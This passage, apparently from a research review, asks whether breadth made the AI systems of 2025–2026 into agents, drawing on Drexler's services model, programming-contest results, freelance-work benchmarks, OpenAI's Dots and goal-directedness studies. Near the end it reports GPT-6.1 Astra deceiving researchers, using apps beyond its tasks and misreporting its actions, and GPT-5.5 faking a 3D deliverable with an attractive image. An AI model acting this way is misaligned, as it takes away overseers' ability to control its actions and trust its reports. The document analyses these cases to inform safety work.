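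The finance models had been trained on related tasks, such as answering questions, and that training carried over poorly to error detection. Training on error detection itself worked much better. In tests reported by He and colleagues, it improved the F1 score of Qwen3-14B, another general model, by 10.70%. This suggests that the best specialist is often a good general model with some training on the exact task.

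*Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) supports the same conclusion with evidence from a specialist model. Its 32-billion-parameter finance model beat general Qwen models on three financial tests. It also scored 93.80 on a mathematics test and 68.18 on a test of graduate-level science, matching or beating general models of similar size. Its specialist skill in finance is built on broad general ability.

Whether a specialized or a general model does better seems to depend on how much judgment the task needs. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment philosophies, reports that in earlier research, financial training consistently brought large gains on simple jobs, such as classifying the tone of a news story. It didn't close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. In the paper's own pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat finance models on the harder levels. Those two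 models are also much larger, so the pilot can't show whether breadth or size explains their advantage.

Small specialist models are also useful as parts of larger systems. *FinBERT2* (2025) reports that general search models often do poorly at finding the right financial document, and proposes using small finance models for jobs like this and a general language model to write the answer. The division between specialist and general models is sharper where the input isn't text. According to Drexler, the strongest speech recognition models in mid-2025 had at most about 2 billion parameters, and the strongest robot control models about 0.1 billion, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions or more. He also cites ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that excels at chemistry.

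### A procedure designed by people, or by the model

Somebody also has to decide on the steps in a division of labor. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI, compares a procedure people designed with steps a model chose for itself. The test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high school students. Contestants could submit up to 50 solutions to each of six problems, worth 600 points in total, and needed about 360 points for a gold medal.

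OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1 with extra training in programming. It followed a fixed procedure:

1. People split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote test inputs, and ordinary code grouped the programs that gave the same outputs.
4. A formula, tuned on problems from earlier contests, ranked the groups.
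5. A fixed routine submitted up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

Its successor, o3, received each problem whole. It ran its own programs and revised them after seeing the results. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers on small cases. Nobody had programmed it to do this. OpenAI still used a fixed but very simple rule to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, submitting the 50 that had used the most computation.

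| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi without its selection procedure | 1807 | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The procedure added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, 285 of them from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Then o3, which didn't use the procedure, beat the full system by another 510 points. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had predicted this pattern in a 2019 response to Drexler, quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?* Shah expected structured systems to arrive first, because they need less computation, and a single system trained end to end to overtake them later.

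But o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi, and the version that took the IOI test was trained on newer data. OpenAI did not run o3 with o1-ioi's procedure, or let an equally trained o1-ioi choose its own steps. The result shows that a stronger model can succeed without a designed procedure, but not how much of its strength came from choosing its own steps.

Designed procedures soon reached gold-medal level too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reached the gold standard at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Its procedure closely resembles the one for o1-ioi. It generates many programs, groups them by behavior, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reached gold on the same problems with 50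 submissions, by combining specialized training with a designed loop that repeatedly generates and refines solutions.

In these systems, the procedure sets the number of attempts and selects which to submit, while the model works out how to solve the problem. That works well when a program can check the answers. OpenAI also tested its models on 65 larger programming projects that had no public tests, so it could not use its hand-crafted tactics. Work in a clinic is usually more like those projects, because no quick test shows whether a patient should come in today.

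Like any service, o3 stops once it has returned an answer. But as models improved, they took over judgments that people had made when designing the procedure. For example, o3 decides how to test a solution, which people decided for o1-ioi.

### A refrigerator that nobody asked about

Drexler's arrangement would work well for the clinic on the morning of the flood. One model generates several plans for the day. Another flags that the first plan keeps the feverish infant waiting for forty minutes and that the second sends the man with the leaking wound across town. A doctor picks the third plan and still has to decide who gets the dry room, but the booking and reminder services move the thirty-eight routine visits.

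Some of the judgment now happens before the doctor sees the proposals. If no proposal mentions examining the infant in the nurse's office, the doctor may not think of it. Critics can catch some omissions, but they also have to decide which omissions matter.

Now suppose the flood also cut the power overnight, and the vaccine refrigerator was warm for several hours before the power returned. The booking service keeps offering vaccination appointments, the reminder service tells patients to come, and the billing service charges for the shots. Like a honeybee colony whose usual signals have become misleading, the clinic keeps running efficiently while giving patients vaccines that may have spoiled.

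Drexler's method of filling gaps starts with a request, and in this case nobody has made one. A person or a system first has to recognize that the power cut could affect the vaccines. A temperature alarm would help only if somebody had thought to install one. An orchestrator with broad knowledge might check what else in the building depends on electricity. This would require it to predict consequences that nobody had told it to look for, which a short script cannot do.

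Suppose a nurse then reports that the refrigerator was off all night. The system compares the report with its list of services and finds a similarity of 0.82 to equipment repair and 0.41 to recalling patients. If it always picks the closest match, it sends a technician and marks the problem as solved. It could instead send anything below 0.9 to a person, but that might include hundreds of ordinary requests with unusual wording. An unforeseen case can also score high because it resembles earlier requests, yet need a different response.

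Even when the system detects a gap in its services, training a new one takes data and time. The nurse has to know within minutes whether to give the next shot, so a person or a general model must decide.

Drexler's best answer is that each error should happen only once, because developers can collect experience from every copy of a service and send corrections to all of them. If 10,000 clinics use the same system and the developers fix each error as soon as it appears, a particular clinic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the first to suffer a given error. Asking people for advice also becomes practical, because each answer helps thousands of clinics. The argument is strong for problems that recur but much weaker for combinations of events that happen only once, many of which will occur across 10,000 clinics.

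In *Book Review*, a 2019 essay about Drexler's report, the writer Scott Alexander raises the same problem with a more extreme example, planning a defense against a nuclear attack. Planners have few past cases to learn from, so they rely on common sense from many other areas of life. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work needs a broad model of the world and the ability to learn on the spot, but regards a system that does it as one more service. That is reasonable if the question is whether the system needs goals of its own. But such a service would itself be broad and use judgment, so it can't show that narrow services are enough.

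The people who divide up the work also exercise judgment. Someone had to decide that the reminder service should see the calendar but not the maintenance log, and that choice was sensible until the power failed. Hanson compares such decisions to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Companies tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and buy the rest. By the same reasoning, designers should merge services whose tasks keep affecting one another in unexpected ways. Hanson expects most services to stay fairly small, because past predictions that efficiency would produce a few giant firms mostly failed. Ngo expected more merging because he thought many services would need the same abilities.

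### Is bounded judgment enough?

Dividing routine work into services can remove the need for judgment, because somebody has already used judgment to write the procedure. In new cases, the orchestrator, the people in charge or the designers have to use judgment instead. Drexler accepts this but argues that the judgment can stay within limits. In the 2026 restatement, each system has a defined task, authority and budget. Finishing on time and under budget is a limited aim, so a system has little reason to gather power or resist correction. He also argues elsewhere that AI systems lack an animal's built-in drive to survive.

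Drexler also thinks people can keep the decisions that matter most. In 2019 he distinguished tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones. He agreed that the need for speed would push people to hand over tactical decisions, but argued that strategic decisions usually allow more time. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could make "a quick, gut choice" among them.

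Giving a task a deadline and a budget is a good answer to the worry about standing goals, but it limits only what the system can do with its judgment. Deciding whether forty patients need a second shot takes just as much judgment when the answer is due by noon.

Limits can also fail in the cases that need judgment most. A sensible rule might forbid the reminder service to contact patients about anything except appointments, but that would stop it from warning people about spoiled vaccines. The clinic could allow exceptions in emergencies, but the service would then have to judge what counts as an emergency. The clinic could instead require a person to approve each exception, which is safer as long as someone is available.

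The cost of having people handle unforeseen cases depends on how often such cases come up. If 2% of a clinic's 40 daily appointments involve an unforeseen case, and each case takes ten minutes, staff spend an average of eight minutes a day on them. A company that handles 40,000 appointments a day at the same rate would need about 17 people working eight-hour shifts. If the AI services do everything else for almost nothing, those 17 people could account for most of the cost, and the company would have a strong incentive to give their work to a general model. The company could still give the model one case at a time and have it stop after each.

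## Did breadth turn the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 into agents?

By late 2026, the broadest AI systems were working as agents. They could operate other software for hours or days, check the results and change course when something failed. The leading models clearly meet OpenAI's definition of agents, quoted by Lassiter and Bent, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It is harder to say whether breadth made them agents, because developers were simultaneously changing the models' training, the software around them and the products they sold.

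### From 6 freelance projects to 99

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one client who wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and a tree-care company that wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement to go with a voice recording. The AI succeeds at a project if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

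Import AI (2026) reports that the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects (6) when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% (99), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also found that the model could work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand "subagents", other AI agents that each do part of the job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

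These results show that one system can be both broad and agentic, but not that breadth produced the agency. A model that only answered questions could know everything about ring design and still score zero, because it couldn't open the modeling software. Only agents can do well on the index, so the index can't show whether a system could be broad without being an agent.

The index does provide a clue about what was holding agents back. Researchers often assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability

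p<sup>n</sup>.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and fails a task if it gets any step wrong, would finish 82% of ten-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well, or slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

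This finding is tentative because the three models tested in July succeeded only 73 times in total. But it suggests that agents failed more often because they lacked a particular skill than because they lost track of a long task. If so, wider skills give people more reason to run a model as an agent, though they may not turn it into one.

### An assistant that looks for work

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with another appointment. It also helped fill in an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents.

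OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, describes Dots as assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. A Dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or keep looking for customers as the user's business grows.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, and each Dot gets its own cloud computer. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of internet bills presumably didn't change with the launch. It began to watch them because OpenAI gave it a computer, access to people's accounts and a reason to keep checking. The comparison is informal, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra with products like this in mind, but it shows how much of a system's agency can come from product decisions.

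Those decisions also depend on money. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says OpenAI offered the agents first to subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan partly because Dots use a lot of computing power. OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan once it had made them more efficient. Meta plans to fund its rival agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions. Under that plan, Meta would earn nothing from advice that never leads to a purchase, so it has a direct reason to prefer an agent over a tool, as Gwern's economic argument predicts.

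### The same model in different software

Developers call the program that runs a model in a loop a "harness" or "scaffold". It returns the result of each action to the model, and may also store notes, provide tools or prompt the model to check its work.

Some comparisons hold the model fixed and change only the harness. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports that one model got three different scores on SWE-bench Pro, a software repair test, and that the choice of harness changes scores by 10 to 20 points.

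A weak result in one harness is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. But comparing harnesses shows only that a better one can improve an agent, not that it can turn a non-agent into one. It also can't show how much breadth contributed, because the model's breadth stays the same. Testing that would require putting narrower models in the same harnesses. If those models gained little from the better harnesses, breadth would be part of what lets a model make use of a harness. ARC-AGI-3 might suit this experiment, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments.

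A harness can also supply some of an agent's persistence. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. It improved the results by adding a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the second approves or the budget runs out.

Harnesses can't explain the whole rise, though, because the agents that finished 6 projects in 2025 also had them. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was using newer models in stronger harnesses, with up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Since all of this changed together, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 6 projects to 38.

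Leaderboards often have the same problem. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, each entry is a model paired with a harness. The top entry, Gemini 4 Carbon in a harness called ALE-Claw, passed 45.9% of the tasks. The sixth, Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 41%. The gap is only six tasks, and a different harness might easily reverse it.

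### Are broader models better agents?

Anthropic's results on Humanity's Last Exam give a rough measure of breadth of knowledge, because the exam tests reasoning across many academic subjects.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

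GPT-6 Astra did worse than Fable 5.1 on the exam but slightly better at freelance work. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by about an eighth, while the freelance score more than doubled. Fable 5.2 probably improved in some way besides knowing more subjects, such as using software or noticing mistakes. But four models are too few to measure the relationship between the two scores, and an academic exam covers only one kind of breadth. Learning to edit video, for example, would make a model broader without raising its exam score.

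Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks may explain the rest of the improvement. It can teach a model to recover from errors and check its work, as OpenAI's o3 did in programming contests. But scores for finished models can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because one version differs from the next in many other ways.

To separate the effect of breadth from that of training on long jobs, developers could take copies of a single text-trained model and give some of them reinforcement learning on long jobs and others the same amount on single questions. Within each group, some copies would practice one kind of work and others fifty. If the copies that practiced fifty kinds behaved more like agents on unfamiliar jobs than those that practiced one, even when they had trained only on single questions, breadth would be part of the cause.

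### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model can fail at a job because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>).

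R is the model's actual score, R<sub>0</sub> is the score from acting at random, and R<sub>c</sub> is the score it would get by fully using its abilities. A value of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if its score is low.

In the simplest task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find R<sub>c</sub>, the experimenters first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building.

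For example, with five blocks, a tower of two picked at random averages 15 centimeters, and a tower of the tallest two is 17.5 centimeters high. If a model measures well enough to average 17 centimeters but averages 16.5, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. One of its readings was 11.32 centimeters, taller than any block in the experiment could be.

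In the other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. One version replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

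Models often didn't fully use their abilities to pursue a goal. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a particular arrangement of blocks when that was its whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Models that could already write essays and code still skimped on measuring five blocks, which we wouldn't expect if breadth automatically made models pursue goals.

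Everitt and colleagues point out that the models may have skimped because developers trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The experiment also left out reasoning models, because they often made up the environment's replies. So it shows that a broad model can be a half-hearted agent, but it provides little evidence about the much more persistent systems of late 2026.

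### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with layouts from completely open to mazes.

The model made a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as "go right first". When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

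The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress, so what looks like a goal that nobody assigned may be a habit.

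Next, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry, but on average they put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one. This may mean the model was pursuing the right goal with a faulty map. But there are only four possible moves, so a faulty reconstruction would also make some mistakes look correct by chance.

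Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time but became worse at predicting five or more moves. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then concentrate on its next step.

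This evidence is weaker than that from the Sokoban network, where researchers changed the plan and the network followed the new one. Arghal and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity, but this affected its moves only when they changed every layer at once.

### Is the goal in the observer's description?

The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A common approach they discuss attributes a goal to a system if the goal predicts its behavior, but several goals can fit the same behavior. A mouse that keeps moving toward cheese may want to eat that particular piece, eat any cheese, or end its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding details to a goal produces more candidates, and behavior may never show which is right.

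Other agents make it harder to work out what a mouse wants. If a second mouse wants the cheese too, the first may walk away from it as a bluff. An observer then needs to know what the first mouse believes about the second, including what it thinks the second believes about it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be detected in its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than guessing. They conclude that different networks can store the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognize it.

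That experiment is less persuasive than the argument about descriptions. A network that sorts points into two groups isn't pursuing anything, so it is an odd system to search for a goal. Bush and colleagues probed the changing activity of one network rather than the fixed weights of many, and they found plans that they could alter.

The argument about descriptions does apply to Dots. We could describe a Dot as having one standing goal, to save its user money, or a list of separate jobs, such as checking bills and comparing prices. Its behavior this week may fit both descriptions, but they predict different behavior if the user cancels the bill-checking job. A Dot with the standing goal would look for savings elsewhere, while a Dot with the list would just do the remaining jobs. So experiments can rule out some descriptions, even if no measurement can identify a single true goal.

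Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice. They recommend realistic simulations, where researchers can observe an agent's persistence over time without first deciding what its goal is.

### Assigned goals, standing goals and overreach

Most of the agents in this record pursue assigned goals. An agent on the Remote Labor Index, for example, delivers a ring design and is finished. Dots come closer to having standing goals, because they keep looking for ways to help from one task to the next. But OpenAI designed them to do this, and users supply many of the particular aims. Users must also approve some important steps, including purchases, Ortiz reports. In OpenAI's own example, a Dot waits for approval before requesting a refund. So a standing goal can be a product feature with limits that people set.

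A model that developed a standing goal nobody had given it would be more worrying. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to do things beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and whether it reported its actions accurately, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

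This is evidence that training can produce behavior developers don't want. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, so greater independence may have come with a greater tendency to overstep. But overstepping doesn't show that a model has a standing goal. A model might open an app without permission just to finish its current job, then hide this because training rewarded reports that looked good. The Center for AI Safety found a milder case on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The shortcut helped it complete the assignment, or at least appear to.

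Rajcic and Søgaard cite research that found goals in agents' written reasoning that departed from their instructions. They caution that it's uncertain how often this would happen in real use, and that people have to interpret the reasoning. To establish that a model has a standing goal, researchers would need to find the same unassigned aim in many unrelated tasks and show that the model gives up some success at those tasks to pursue it. The experiment with the useless key is a small example of such a test. GPT-OSS-20B usually took the key when it lay on one of two equally short routes, but in the grids with an unneeded key and no door, it left the key alone in 83% of runs.

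The record of 2025 and 2026 best supports the claim that people choose to build agents. OpenAI put an existing model into software that kept it running, connected it to people's accounts and charged for the result. It also decided not to sell a newer model that overstepped, which shows that a company can choose not to release an agent. There is also some evidence that training tends to produce agency, since newer models complete far more long tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what its developers wanted. However, none of these comparisons separates the effect of training on many kinds of task from the effect of training on long tasks.

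The record gives little support to the claim that breadth requires agency, because the main tests accept only agents. A better test would divide the same 240 freelance projects among services that each do one step and stop, and use a fixed script to combine their work. If this setup, without human intervention, finished as many projects as Fable 5.2, that would be strong evidence that breadth doesn't require agency. If it failed mainly when projects took an unexpected turn, that would show where planning or judgment was missing.
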